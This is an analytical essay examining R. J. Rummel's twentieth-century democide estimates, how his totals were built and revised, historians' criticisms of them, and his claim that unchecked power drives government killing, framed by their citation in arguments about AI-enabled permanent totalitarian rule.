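# Rummel's democide estimates and their use in arguments about AI and permanent totalitarian rule

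## What Rummel counted, and how the total rose from 169 to 262 million

R. J. Rummel (1932–2014) was a political scientist at the University of Hawaii who spent years estimating how many people governments murdered in the twentieth century. In 1994 he put the total at 169 million, and in 2005 he raised it to 262 million.

His figures also appear in discussions of artificial intelligence and the long-term future. Writers there use *lock-in* to mean that a political order or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. A totalitarian regime is a dictatorship that seeks control over nearly all of social life, usually in the name of an official ideology. *Stable totalitarianism*, one form of lock-in, is such a regime that lasts for centuries, millennia or indefinitely and might cover the whole world. Nobody has yet lived under stable totalitarianism, so people who want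 to describe how bad it would be cite the death tolls of real dictatorships.

### What counts as democide

Rummel counted what he called *democide*. In *Definition of Democide*, he gave its core meaning as the "intentional government killing of an unarmed person or people", and he modelled it on the ordinary crime of murder. Murder doesn't depend on the victim's race or the killer's motive, and it includes causing a death through reckless disregard for life. Rummel applied both rules to governments.

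The recklessness clause greatly affects the totals. Hundreds of thousands of Soviet prisoners died on the way to labour camps from heat, cold, hunger and thirst, or were killed by guards and criminals. The Soviet government did not want to lose their labour, but Rummel counted the deaths as democide on the grounds that officials who send people into such conditions have in practice chosen the result. The same reasoning covers deaths inside the camps. *Death by Government* (Rummel, 1994) attributes 39.5 million deaths to Soviet concentration and labour camps, nearly a quarter of its worldwide total.

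Rummel counted famine deaths as democide only if the authorities withheld aid or knowingly made the famine deadlier. He therefore included 5 million deaths in Ukraine in 1932–33, which he considered an intentional famine under Stalin. His definition excludes famines caused by foolish policy when the rulers do not know what is happening. This condition determined whether he counted some 38 million deaths in China.

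For wartime deaths, Rummel tried to follow the Geneva Conventions. He excluded soldiers killed in combat and civilians caught in crossfire. He also excluded civilians killed when bombers attacked a munitions plant or a stray bomb hit a school, unless the attackers were reckless about the risk. He counted civilians killed by the indiscriminate bombing of cities or starved by blockades. His total therefore includes deaths from the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and from the largely British blockade of Germany and its allies during and after the First World War. In *China's Bloody Century*, Rummel (1991) noted that he had come to accept indiscriminate urban bombing as democide only after finishing his book on the Soviet Union.

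Rummel also makes two narrower exclusions. He does not count the killing of armed rioters, and he does not count executions for crimes that most countries treat as capital, such as murder or spying, unless the government invented the charge.

Rummel counts a warlord or guerrilla army that rules territory as a de facto government, which is why he attributes 3.5 million deaths to Mao's forces for the years before they took power in 1949. He also counts killings by death squads or gangs when a government approves of them or ignores them.

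Democide is therefore much broader than genocide, although it excludes some acts of genocide. The United Nations Genocide Convention of 1948 covers acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Some of those acts kill nobody, such as preventing births within a group or taking away its children. Rummel left these out and counted only killings, including many that the Convention does not cover. The largest category of these is politicide, the killing of people mainly for their political or social affiliation. He also counted people whom officials shot to fill a quota or worked to death because the state needed labour.

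In *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide*, the political scientist Barbara Harff (2017) pointed out that scholars of genocide want to identify particular governments that have committed particular crimes under international law, whereas the study of democide leads to the condemnation of whole categories of government. The counts differ as a result. Harff and her colleague Ted Gurr had found at most 16 million deaths from genocide and politicide since the Second World War. Rummel, in *20th Century Democide*, considered this a gross underestimate because it was less than half of his own figure for Communist China alone. He classed only 38.6 million of his 169 million deaths as genocide, so anyone who quotes the full total as a toll of genocide overstates his genocide figure more than fourfold.

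In Rummel's later tables, 129.9 million of the 169 million victims were domestic and 39.3 million, or 23 percent, were foreigners. It is therefore inaccurate to describe all the victims as killed "by their own governments", as people often do. Rummel encouraged this description in the 1991 book, where he wrote of well over 100 million people "murdered by their governments since 1900". Nazi Germany is the extreme case among the largest killers, since nearly all the people it murdered lived in countries it had invaded. Rummel also counted almost 6 million people killed by militarist Japan and recorded none of them as domestic victims.

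### The totals

In the 1994 book, Rummel estimated that four regimes had each murdered more than 10 million people. Together, these deaths make up about three quarters of his total.

| Regime | Years | Democide (millions) | Domestic victims (millions) | Genocide (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1917–87 | 61.9 | 54.8 | 10.0 |
| Communist China | 1949–87 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 0.4 |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–45 | 20.9 | 0.8 | 16.3 |
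| Nationalist China | 1928–49 | 10.2 | all | none |

Each entry is a mid-estimate, the single figure that Rummel chose between the lowest and highest estimates for a case and added to his totals. He wrote that the true number of dead could conceivably be near 360 million.

The world total in the book, 169,198,000, covers 1900 to 1987. Rummel began collecting data in 1986 and set the cutoff at 1987 so that he would not have to keep changing his sums. The total therefore excludes later killings in Iraq, Burundi, Bosnia, Sudan and elsewhere. For 1900 to 1999, he used 174 million.

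Rummel raised the total to 262 million in 2005, eleven years after *Death by Government* was published. Writers often credit the new figure to the book. A likely reason is that he posted a notice giving it as the new world total on the web page that carries the book's contents and preface. The printed book never changed, and its seventh paperback printing, from 2009, still has "169,198,000 Murdered" as the title of the first chapter.

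Rummel announced the revision in two mass emails, which a colleague then posted online as Rummel (2005), *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China*. The arithmetic is short:

174 million + 38 million (famine in China) + 50 million (European colonies) = 262 million

Rummel left every other figure unchanged. The two additions come to 88 million, about a third of the final total, and rest on decisions he announced on 29 November and 11 December. Reason's memorial piece, *A Moment for the Late R.J. Rummel*, attributed the rising numbers to continuing research, in which he gathered records of colonial misdeeds and of killing by secretive communist governments. That description is generous for the last 88 million, because the emails show Rummel changing his mind after reading other people's books.

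### The famine in China

Between 1958 and 1962, tens of millions of people starved in China during and after the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise quickly and move the peasants into communes. In a chapter on the period in his 1991 book, Rummel counted 10.7 million victims of democide, but he deliberately left out those who died in the famine.

At the time, Rummel believed that Mao's policies had caused the famine, but that Mao had been misled about it and changed course when he found out. In this account, commune and district managers exaggerated their harvests because they feared the consequences of missing a quota. Leaders in Beijing believed the reports, concluded that there was food to spare and exported it. When travelling officials reported hunger, the leadership sent an investigative team, learned of mass starvation, stopped the exports and began to import food. Rummel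 therefore considered the famine a disaster of government and thought that scholars who called it mass murder were being sloppy.

Rummel changed his mind because of two books by Jung Chang: her family memoir *Wild Swans* and, above all, *Mao: The Unknown Story*, the 2005 biography she wrote with her husband, the historian Jon Halliday. He concluded from the biography that Mao knew about the famine from the beginning, did not care, and tried to take still more food from the peasants to pay for his international ambitions until a meeting of 7,000 senior party members overruled him. He wrote of the scholars he had criticised, "They were right and I was wrong". He offered no evidence of his own, but referred readers who might doubt the biography to its long bibliography and its hundreds of interviews with communist cadres and former high officials.

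Historians disagree about Mao's intent. Some stress that the state went on taking grain after news of starvation had reached the top, and they conclude that Mao accepted mass death for the sake of his goals. Others emphasise false reports, ideological delusion and the fear that kept officials from telling Mao the truth, which is close to what Rummel had believed for over a decade. Chang and Halliday take the harshest view of Mao, but other specialists on modern China have criticised their handling of sources. Their account is therefore weak support for counting 38 million deaths as democide, even if the conclusion turns out to be right.

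Rummel also claimed more than his definition required when he wrote, "So, the famine was intentional". Under that definition, it was enough that officials knew of the starvation and kept taking grain, even if Mao wanted no one to starve. The count therefore depends on when they knew. Rummel moved from zero to 38 million in one step, but if the leadership learned the truth partway through, only the deaths after that point are democide, and the right number lies somewhere between zero and the full toll.

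The size of the toll is uncertain too. Rummel's earlier estimate was 27 million dead from hunger and associated disease, and he knew of estimates as high as 40 million. He adopted Chang and Halliday's 38 million "given their sources". If he had kept his own figure, the world total would have been 251 million. Some deaths may also be counted twice. If the 38 million covers all deaths above the normal rate in those years, it includes people who were beaten or worked to death, many of whom Rummel had already counted in the 10.7 million he recorded for 1959–63.

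Adding the famine raised Rummel's death toll for the Chinese communists, before and after 1949, from 38.7 million to 76.7 million. The new total was higher than his figure for the Soviet government.

### The colonial deaths

According to *Democide and Democracy* (Spencer, 2005), the other addition began when Rummel read *King Leopold's Ghost*, Adam Hochschild's history of the Congo Free State. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the state as his private possession until 1908. His agents forced the population to work, and they killed, maimed and starved people on an enormous scale.

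Rummel had almost entirely missed this. After eight years of searching for cases, he had a total of 870,000 colonial deaths for all the European powers in Africa and Asia from 1900 onwards, and only a low estimate of 25,000 for the Free State. When he went back to the literature, he found much higher figures. The British consul Roger Casement had estimated in 1904 that as many as 3 million Congolese had died since 1888. Later writers gave at least 5 million, or between 5 and 8 million, and one put the fall in population at 21.5 million. Hochschild's figure was 10 million, half of the original population, and Rummel settled on the same number.

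He then generalised, reasoning that the European powers had all used forced labour in their colonies to extract resources and carry loads, and that forced labour kills through beatings, punishment and deprivation wherever it operates. He judged the British the least brutal, and Leopold, the French, the Germans and the Portuguese the worst. He compared colonial Africa to one giant gulag in which each colony was a separate camp. On this basis he estimated "something like 50 million" deaths across colonised Africa and Asia between 1900 and independence, and thought even that might be too low.

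Of the 50 million, 10 million are for the Congo, where there are competing estimates. The other 40 million are an extrapolation, which Rummel did not break down by colony, decade or cause in his December email. By contrast, for the 1994 book and the three volumes before it, he had recorded almost 8,200 estimates from over a thousand sources and published his tables so that others could check them. For the colonies, he referred readers to a post on his blog. He later reported on his home page, *Freedom, Democracy, Peace; Power, Democide, and War*, that Google had accidentally erased the whole blog.

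Even the Congo figure fits the total badly. Hochschild's 10 million covers 1885 to 1920, so some of those people died before 1900 and do not belong in a twentieth-century count. It is also an estimate of population loss, which includes epidemic deaths and missing births as well as people shot by soldiers or worked to death by overseers. Epidemic deaths count as democide only where the authorities knowingly made the epidemic worse, and missing births do not count at all.

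If Leopold's regime alone killed millions after 1900, Rummel was right that the old figure of 870,000 for all colonies combined was far too low. But the 50 million is a guess about scale, and it could be wrong by tens of millions in either direction.

### How much of the total is totalitarian

Most of the colonial deaths were unrelated to totalitarian rule. In *Democide in Totalitarian States*, Rummel defined a totalitarian state as one whose government is not limited by a constitution or by rival powers in society, does not answer to the public in competitive elections, and uses its power to control every aspect of life, including family, religion, business and education. Colonial administrations ruled harshly and often without any check, but they did not try to control every aspect of life.

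In the 1994 book, Rummel attributed "nearly 128 million" deaths, or 76 percent of the 169 million total, to Nazi Germany and the communist *megamurderers*, his word for regimes that killed a million people or more. (The regimes he named in that passage add up to only 126.3 million in his own table; North Korea, which he listed separately as a suspected case, makes up the difference. The book also has a heading of 128,168,000, but that is the sum for the four largest killers and includes Nationalist China.) Adding the famine raises the 128 million to 166 million, but the world total rose faster, so the share falls to 63 percent of 262 million.

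A wider definition gives a somewhat higher figure. Rummel's table of regime types has 138 million deaths under totalitarian governments of every kind, probably because he placed militarist Japan among them. Adding the famine raises this to 176 million, or 67 percent of the revised total. The remaining 86 million consist of the 50 million added for the colonies, about 29 million under authoritarian governments, 2 million killed by democracies, mostly foreigners in wartime, and about 5 million that his regime table, which stops at 1987, leaves unassigned. Under either definition, at least 80 million of the 262 million did not die under totalitarian rule, so it is a mistake to cite the number as the toll of totalitarianism.

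Rummel's November email, which also reached readers of the economics blog Marginal Revolution through *Democide* (2005), gave a world total of 174 million "of which communist regimes murdered about 148,000,000". The 85 percent share this implies seems too high, because the 148 million appears to be his earlier communist total of 110 million plus the 38 million famine deaths, while the 174 million leaves those deaths out. Including them in both totals makes the communist share 148 of 212 million, or 70 percent. After the colonial revision twelve days later, it is 56 percent.

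## How the estimates were made, and what historians dispute

Rummel based his total of 169 million on figures that other people had published, not on archival research. He combined them by a procedure that ended in his own judgement.

### From published estimates to a world total

For each regime, Rummel looked for the lowest and highest published estimates of every kind of killing, such as summary executions, prison deaths and disappearances. He deliberately used partisan sources because he wanted the extremes. His examples were communist publications on American atrocities in Vietnam and official Iraqi figures for Kurdish deaths, and he conceded that his references include many items "no self-respecting scholar would list normally". He reduced the estimates for each kind of killing to one low and one high figure, then added up the lows to get his minimum for the regime and the highs to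 get his maximum.

Rummel thought the true number of dead for a regime very probably lay between the sum of all the lowest estimates and the sum of all the highest. He then chose a mid-estimate within that range, guided by the events, the kinds of estimate available and the best specialist works in English. He used no formula for this step and called the result a "subjective probability". For the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, his range was 600,000 to 3 million, and he chose 2 million.

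Rummel applied the procedure to 219 regimes and groups and added up the mid-estimates. The upper bound of nearly 360 million in the 1994 book is the sum of all the high estimates. Rummel (2005) gave the matching lower bound in *Democratic Peace Q&A*, where the full range is 76,543,000 to 359,348,000.

Rummel gave these numbers in reply to a reader who accused him of choosing high figures for totalitarian regimes, and he pointed out that his total is much closer to the low end. That is true in absolute terms, but the total is 2.2 times the minimum and the maximum is 2.1 times the total, so proportionally it is almost exactly in the middle. Being near the low end is also reassuring only if the high end is realistic, and some of his ranges are enormous. His range for Communist China ran from 6 million to 102.7 million.

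Figures such as 35,236,000 for China look exact because Rummel left his sums unrounded so that readers could match the book to his tables. He wrote that his totals were "with little doubt, wrong", and that he would be amazed if later research came within 10 percent of them. He noted that even for the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, the best estimates differed by 41 percent after 45 years of research.

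### Which errors cancel

The accuracy of a total built this way depends on whether the errors in the individual estimates are independent. Suppose a researcher adds up 100 massacres, each with a best estimate of 1 million dead that could be wrong by half a million either way. Adding all the lows gives 50 million and adding all the highs gives 150 million. If the errors are independent, the true total would almost never be at either extreme, because all 100 estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. Most of the errors cancel, and the uncertainty of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of cases: 0.5 million × √100 = 5 million. The total is then about 95 to 105 million.

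If the sources share a bias and overstate the deaths in every massacre by 30 percent, an estimated total of 100 million corresponds to a true total of about 77 million. The errors don't cancel, and adding another hundred cases from the same kind of source doesn't help.

Even without a shared bias, errors would cancel less in Rummel's data than in the example, because his 219 cases are very unequal in size. Errors on dozens of regimes that killed a few thousand people each cannot offset an error of 20 million on the Soviet Union. If each of his mid-estimates were uncertain by half, with independent errors, the world total would still be uncertain by about 38 million either way, compared with less than 6 million if all 219 cases were the same size.

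### The dispute over Yugoslavia

The historian Tomislav Dulić tested Rummel's method on Yugoslavia in *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004). Rummel had attributed 1,072,000 deaths to Josip Broz Tito's communist government, most of them during the last year of the Second World War and just after it. Dulić checked Rummel's sources and found that they consisted largely of hearsay and unscholarly claims by highly biased authors. One of these authors was Ivo Omrčanin, a former foreign ministry official of the fascist Croatian state that Tito's forces had defeated.

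Rummel's own account shows how much such a source could influence his estimates. In *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide*, he discussed Omrčanin's claim that the Chetniks, a Serbian guerrilla force, had killed 500,000 Croats. He was "troubled" by the number because Omrčanin did not justify it and nobody else had given one close to it. Although he thought it improbable, he kept it as his high estimate and set his mid-estimate at a fifth of it, or 100,000 deaths.

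Rummel's categories for killings by Tito's government overlapped, since a murdered Croat might also appear in a count of murdered "collaborators". For his low estimate, he assumed that 75 percent of the Croats were already in the other categories. He assumed 50 percent for the middle estimate and 25 percent for the high one, and cited no evidence for any of these percentages. His totals ranged from 585,000 to 2,130,000. The three published totals he had found for the regime's killings were all below his minimum. He set them aside because two covered only part of the killing and the third had no stated basis.

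Dulić compared the results with demographic research from the former Yugoslavia. He concluded that the mid-estimates were much too high and that they contradicted Rummel's own data on how many people were missing from the population. The best-known demographic studies, by Bogoljub Kočović and Vladimir Žerjavić, put Yugoslavia's war deaths at about 1 million, including soldiers. Rummel used the official post-war figure of 1.7 million as a check, but that figure began as a hurried calculation of demographic loss, which also includes children who were never born. His minimum for democide by all sides in wartime Yugoslavia was 1.23 million. This included some German and Italian prisoners, but probably too few to explain the difference. Rummel had considered it very improbable that the sum of the low estimates would exceed the true number, but it seems to have done so here.

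Dulić also disputed the idea that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel. Because no estimate of the dead can fall below zero, a single inflated claim can raise the middle figure more than any underestimate can lower it when the high and low estimates are so far apart.

Rummel called his reply "One-Thirteenth of a Data Point Does Not a Generalization Make". According to Gleditsch (2017), in *R.J. Rummel*, Rummel dismissed Dulić's overall claims because Dulić had dealt with only part of the period covered by the Yugoslav estimate. Rummel added that people who reject his numbers should produce better ones. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) answered that Rummel had avoided the central point, the quality of the sources. A case study of a method may well have implications for other cases in which the author used the same method. Dulić left open whether a revision would change the results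 significantly.

Rummel and Dulić were each partly right. Removing the deaths attributed to Tito's government would lower Rummel's total of 169 million by only 0.6 percent. But Dulić had raised a doubt about every case with similar sources, and the Soviet Union is by far the largest of these.

### The Soviet Union

Rummel estimated Soviet democide at 61.9 million deaths, more than a third of his world total, with a range of 28.3 to 126.9 million. He estimated that 39.5 million of these people, nearly two thirds, died in the Gulag, the system of forced labour camps, or on the way there.

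*61,911,000 Victims* explains how Rummel estimated deaths in the camps. For many of the years he covered, he had estimates of the number of prisoners but not of deaths. He therefore gathered published death rates, which gave him a low of 10 percent a year, a middle value of 20 and a high of 28, and applied them to the estimated camp population. He then combined the results with the death tolls he could find in the literature. For the Second World War, he used a range of 9 to 12.3 million prisoners at a time and arrived at about 11 million dead.

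Rummel knew that his totals depended heavily on the death rates he assumed, so he tested them. When he cut the rates for camps, transit and deportation by three quarters, the Soviet total fell only to 41.6 million, which he took as a sign that the result was robust. But the total held up partly because he had averaged his calculations with published death tolls, which stayed the same throughout the test. He also found his totals consistent with the average of other writers' estimates. He had built his totals from the same literature, however, so this check could show only that he had represented it fairly. If former prisoners, defectors and Western authors had all overestimated the size of the camps, neither test would have revealed it.

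Rummel's Soviet volume came out in 1990, just as historians were beginning to publish records from the Soviet archives. Those records show that the camps and labour colonies never held much more than 2.5 million people at once, and held 2 million or fewer during the war. Rummel's estimate of the wartime camp population was more than four times too large. His death rates were not absurd for the worst years, since roughly a quarter of camp prisoners died in 1942, but they were far too high for most other years.

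A fair comparison has to cover the same years and the same victims. The table is limited to Stalin's rule.

| Deaths under Stalin | Rummel (millions) | Archives and later research (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Camps and transit | 32.6 | about 1.7 recorded in the camps |
| Executions and other terror | at least 4.6 | about 0.8 recorded political executions |
| Famine he counted as intentional | 5.3 | about 4 in Ukraine, 1932–33 |
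| All democide of Soviet citizens | 42.7 | 6 to 9 |

The last figure on the right comes from the historian Timothy Snyder, who estimated in 2011 that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or about 9 million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps. He included some foreigners, so the gap with Rummel's estimate is slightly wider than it looks.

The archives are incomplete. Camp officials released prisoners who were about to die, which kept those deaths out of the camp statistics, and deaths in transit often went unrecorded. The historian Golfo Alexopoulos has argued on such grounds that the Gulag killed at least 6 million people, an estimate that other specialists dispute. But even 6 million is less than a fifth of Rummel's figure for the same years.

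Rummel said his number was much higher than those that came out of Russia after 1989 because the lower counts mostly cover the 1930s. He said they leave out killings under Lenin, during and after the Second World War, and under Stalin's successors, and that many omit foreigners, including millions of prisoners of war. This is a good reason not to compare his total of 61.9 million with a count of Soviet citizens killed under Stalin. He attributed about 4 million deaths to Lenin and about 7 million to the killing of foreigners over the whole Soviet period. But the 42.7 million in the table already excludes all these groups except citizens killed in Stalin's later years, whom Snyder also counts. The estimates still differ by more than 30 million for largely the same people.

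Part of Rummel's defence also conflicts with his earlier work. He said that Robert Conquest's figure of 20 million, from *The Great Terror*, covered the 1930s and that his own total for those years was nearly the same. But in his Soviet volume, he had treated Conquest's 20 million as a minimum for the whole of Stalin's rule, including camp deaths up to 1950. Conquest later lowered his estimate, writing in a 2007 preface that all the terrors of the Soviet regime together could hardly have killed fewer than about 15 million people.

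Specialists on the Soviet Union have harshly criticized Rummel's estimates. Gleditsch cites a 1991 review by Geoffrey Swain, who complained that Rummel used no Russian-language sources, treated all secondary works as equally valuable and assumed that every camp prisoner was innocent. The last complaint matters less, because Rummel's definition of democide also covers working a convicted thief to death. In a 2008 research review for a Swedish government agency, Klas-Göran Karlsson and Michael Schoenhals compared Rummel's figure of 61.9 million with the political scientist Jerry Hough's suggestion that Stalin's terror had claimed only tens of thousands of victims. They considered both figures products of ideology and sweeping speculation. They doubted that Rummel's work belonged in a research review, and mentioned it because bloggers were interested in him.

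### Whether the errors matter

In a 1996 review of *Death by Government*, Barbara Harff wrote that Rummel's choices were almost always "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses". She quoted this criticism again in 2017 but was much more sympathetic to his work. She argued that a researcher who compares the whole world has to rely on country experts, who often have poor data themselves. Colonial governments kept few records of births and deaths, and perpetrators seldom record their crimes. In her view, nobody can expect precision under these conditions, and Rummel had done what he could by reporting ranges.

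Her own work on Cambodia shows the problem with starting with high estimates. She had used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million deaths under the Khmer Rouge, reasoning that one should assume higher death rates at first because the perpetrators will not disclose them. She lowered them when she found a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

But "almost always" is too strong. Rummel's 2 million for the Khmer Rouge is within the range of later scholarship, and his 5.3 million for Jews killed in the Holocaust is lower than most historians' figures. His estimates are most reliable where others had already done careful demographic or documentary work, and least reliable where he had to depend on guesses about closed countries.

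The Holocaust historian Yehuda Bauer defended Rummel differently, writing that even if the critics were right, a total 10, 20 or even 30 percent lower would make no difference to Rummel's general conclusions. But replacing Rummel's Soviet figure of 61.9 million with Conquest's later minimum of 15 million lowers the world total by 47 million, or 28 percent. That is nearly Bauer's full 30 percent, without any change to the figure for China. Bauer was also defending Rummel's conclusions about governments, which need only a rough ranking of regimes, so his argument does not support citing 169 million as the number of people killed.

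Rummel made a similar argument in the Soviet volume, writing that there is no moral difference between murdering 20 million people and murdering 60 million, and that for moral and policy purposes one might as well use his lowest figure. He later said that what mattered to him was the order of magnitude, and that practically all estimates had Stalin killing more than 10 million, though Snyder's count is lower than that.

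### Other scholars' totals

The best-known rival to Rummel's estimates is in *The Black Book of Communism*, a 1997 collection by French historians. In the introduction, its editor Stéphane Courtois attributed close to 100 million deaths to communist regimes, including deaths from executions, deportations, labour camps and famine. The figures he listed add up to about 94 million, with 65 million for China and 20 million for the Soviet Union. Two of the main contributors, Nicolas Werth and Jean-Louis Margolin, publicly rejected the total and accused Courtois of being obsessed with reaching 100 million. Werth, who wrote the Soviet chapters, put the Soviet toll at about 15 million.

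Courtois counted the Chinese famine, so his total should be compared with Rummel's communist total after Rummel added the famine too, 148 million. Rummel's total is 54 million higher, and the Soviet Union accounts for 42 million of the difference.

In *Red Holocaust* (2010), the economist Steven Rosefielde estimated that communist states killed roughly 60 million people in peacetime, and possibly tens of millions more. He included executions, ethnic cleansing, lethal forced labour and starvation used as terror, but because he focused on peacetime, he left out much that Rummel counted.

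The political scientist Benjamin Valentino studied *mass killing*, which he defined as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. He included deaths from starvation, exposure and forced labour if a government deliberately created the conditions. In *Final Solutions* (2004), he estimated 21 to 70 million deaths for the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia combined, and 60 to 150 million for all mass killing by governments in the twentieth century. Rummel's figure of 169 million exceeds that range, although Rummel also counted massacres too small to meet Valentino's threshold.

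## Whether more powerful governments kill more

Rummel collected death tolls to explain them. His explanation was the Power Principle, which he summed up as "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely". He argued that the more freely rulers can act on their own wishes, the more they make war and murder people at home and abroad.

### How unchecked power leads to killing

In a democracy, most people belong to several groups with competing interests, such as a church, a union, a company and a political party. Rummel called the resulting divided loyalties *cross-pressures* and argued that they make it hard for one purpose to dominate a society or its leaders. An elite that meant to murder its own citizens would need an almost fanatical common purpose. Even if a few leaders had one, others would object, journalists might find out, and unhappy officials could leak the plan. Democratic habits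 also help prevent such killing, because people who expect to win later can accept losing a vote.

Dictators face few of these obstacles, but Rummel did not think that they all kill. He treated unchecked power as a necessary cause that still needs a trigger. A war, the death of a popular leader or the loss of a foreign protector may weaken a group that the rulers already hate or fear. The rulers then need only an excuse, such as an assassination or an attempted coup. Rummel thought this was why most democide happens during or just after a war or revolution. In his account, racism and ideology make killing more likely, but only where rulers have the power to carry it out.

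Democracies have also killed many foreign civilians, mostly by bombing cities. Rummel argued that these killings support his principle because officials carried them out in secret and so escaped the usual checks. British officials told the House of Commons that their bombers were attacking military targets when the policy was to hit workers' homes. But secrecy doesn't explain every case. President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima within a day. He called the city an army base, but most Americans approved even after they knew more. A simpler explanation is that elections protect voters, and the people of Hiroshima couldn't vote in the United States. This fits a version of the principle in Rummel's *Statistics of Democide* (1997), where he wrote that rulers are least likely to kill when they must answer to the people they might murder.

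### Deaths by type of government

Rummel's totals for 1900 to 1987 follow the order that his principle predicts. The table also shows how they change under two alternative assumptions.

| Type of government | Rummel's mid-estimates (millions) | With 15 million for the Soviet Union | Without the three largest killers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian | 138 | 91 | 20 |
| Authoritarian | 29 | 29 | 29 |
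| Democratic | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Democracies account for about 1 percent of Rummel's total. He added that India, Peru, and Spain (during and after its civil war) accounted for about 90 percent of the citizens whom democracies killed at home. Each of these governments was either only marginally democratic, in his view, or fighting insurgents.

Errors in the data are unlikely to reverse this order. The second column replaces Rummel's Soviet estimate with Conquest's later minimum of 15 million, and the totalitarian total is still three times the authoritarian one. Rummel also made the stronger claim that his lowest estimates for all totalitarian regimes add up to more than his highest estimates for all authoritarian ones, and that the authoritarian minimum is above the democratic maximum. That claim is less secure, because even his lowest estimate for the Soviet Union was probably too high.

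The order depends much more on a few very large cases. The Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany account for 118 million of the 138 million deaths attributed to totalitarian regimes. Without these three, totalitarian regimes killed fewer people in total than authoritarian ones. There were many more authoritarian regimes, so the average totalitarian regime may still have been deadlier, but the totals alone don't show whether it was.

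The 50 million colonial deaths that Rummel added in 2005 also cast doubt on the small share of killings attributed to democracies. France, Britain and Belgium (which took over the Congo only in 1908) had elected parliaments at home for most or all of the period. If these governments were responsible for even a quarter of the 50 million, the democratic total would rise from 2 million to more than 14 million. Such deaths would undercut the claim that democracies barely kill, but they would still fit the Power Principle, because colonial officials did not answer to the people they ruled.

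### Rummel's own statistical tests

In her 2017 assessment, Harff wrote that, as far as she knew, Rummel had never reported an empirical test of his thesis. But he devoted much of *Statistics of Democide* to such tests, and Harff praised the book's thoroughness in the same assessment.

Rummel compared 214 regimes, of which 141 had committed democide and 73 had not. He rated each on an 18-point scale of *TotalPower*, which combines a score for democracy with one for control over society. Rummel explained in *The Social Field Of Democide*, a chapter of the book, that the Soviet Union and a few other regimes would have determined the results if he had used the raw death tolls. He therefore used logarithms, which count the step from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 as much as the step from 1 million to 10 million. Logarithms also reduce the effect of exaggerated estimates. Cutting the Soviet toll from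 62 million to 15 million lowers its logarithm by only 0.6, on a scale that runs to almost 8.

Average domestic killing rose with each of five levels of TotalPower, although *Statistics of Democide* notes that two of the increases between neighbouring levels were not statistically significant. In a later chapter, *The Social Field and Democide*, Rummel combined six measures, including TotalPower, deaths in war and deaths in rebellions, which together accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the logarithm of total democide. The best predictor was TotalPower squared, which suggests that killing rises faster as a regime approaches total control. The model correctly placed three of the four largest killers above 10 million deaths, but it predicted about 5 million for Nazi Germany instead of 21 million.

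Rummel also tested other explanations. He found no general relationship between democide and ethnic or religious diversity, and the link between democide and power remained after he accounted for wealth and education. But he reported in *Statistics of Democide* that the link disappeared when he looked only at African regimes or only at Muslim ones, although the Power Principle is supposed to hold for both groups.

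The 71 percent probably overstates how well Rummel's model would predict killing by other governments. About a third of the 432 regimes he counted in the period had committed democide, but two thirds of those in his sample had, because he included every regime that had killed and picked the others by judgement. He also chose which variables to keep partly by how well they fitted his theory, and he tested the model on the same regimes he had used to build it.

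### Totals and killing rates

A government's death toll depends on how many people it rules, how long it rules them, and how readily it kills. The Khmer Rouge killed far fewer people than the Chinese communists, but Rummel estimated that they killed more than 31 percent of Cambodia's population in under four years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the share at about a quarter.

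By Rummel's estimates, the Khmer Rouge killed one person in 12 a year, the Vietnamese communists one in 833 and the Chinese communists one in 952. A person would have been far safer in China than in Cambodia, even though the Chinese communists killed over 17 times as many people in total as the Khmer Rouge did.

Rummel's measures predicted these rates poorly, accounting for only about 17 percent of the variation. He pointed out that nearly all the deadliest regimes were very powerful, but many other powerful regimes killed few people or none. He concluded that power is necessary for intense killing but not sufficient. This conclusion is much weaker than "absolute Power kills absolutely", and it doesn't explain why the Khmer Rouge were about 80 times as deadly per person as the Chinese communists.

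### Harff's objections and her study of 126 crises

Harff objected to the slogan for this reason in her 2017 chapter. She called a regime's power "a permissive condition, not a root cause of mass violence", and said that Rummel had made a categorical statement about a matter of probability. Saudi Arabia is one of the world's most authoritarian states, but its executions number only in the hundreds, and she considered Uzbekistan a similar case.

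Rummel had a partial answer to the Saudi example. In *Statistics of Democide*, he distinguished political power, meaning how completely rulers control the government, from totalitarian power, which also includes control of religion, business and the rest of society. Saudi Arabia could score higher than the Soviet Union on political power and still be less totalitarian. But East Germany's government also controlled most of social life, and it killed a far smaller share of its people than the Soviet Union did under Stalin.

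Harff's democratic counterexample was Sri Lanka. By mid-1989, a Marxist movement called the JVP was close to overthrowing the elected government and had refused to negotiate. The government let the military respond as it chose, and death squads killed young men across the poor rural areas where the JVP had most of its support. They killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people before the campaign ended in January 1990. Sri Lanka shows that elections do not always prevent mass killing, even of a country's own citizens, but one case does not refute a claim about averages, and Harff called this one very rare.

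In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) examined why some crises lead to mass murder when most do not. She studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide followed in 35 of them, and she compared conditions in those cases a year before the killing began with conditions in the other 91.

Six conditions raised the risk: autocracy, an earlier genocide or politicide, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, an ideology that justifies persecuting or eliminating a category of people, little foreign trade, and severe recent upheaval. Autocracy had the largest effect. The odds of genocide or politicide were three and a half times as high under autocracies as under full or partial democracies. In a crisis with none of the other five conditions, autocracy raised the probability from about 3 percent to 9 percent. With all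 six conditions present, the probability was 90 percent. The model classified about three quarters of the crises correctly, though it missed Sri Lanka.

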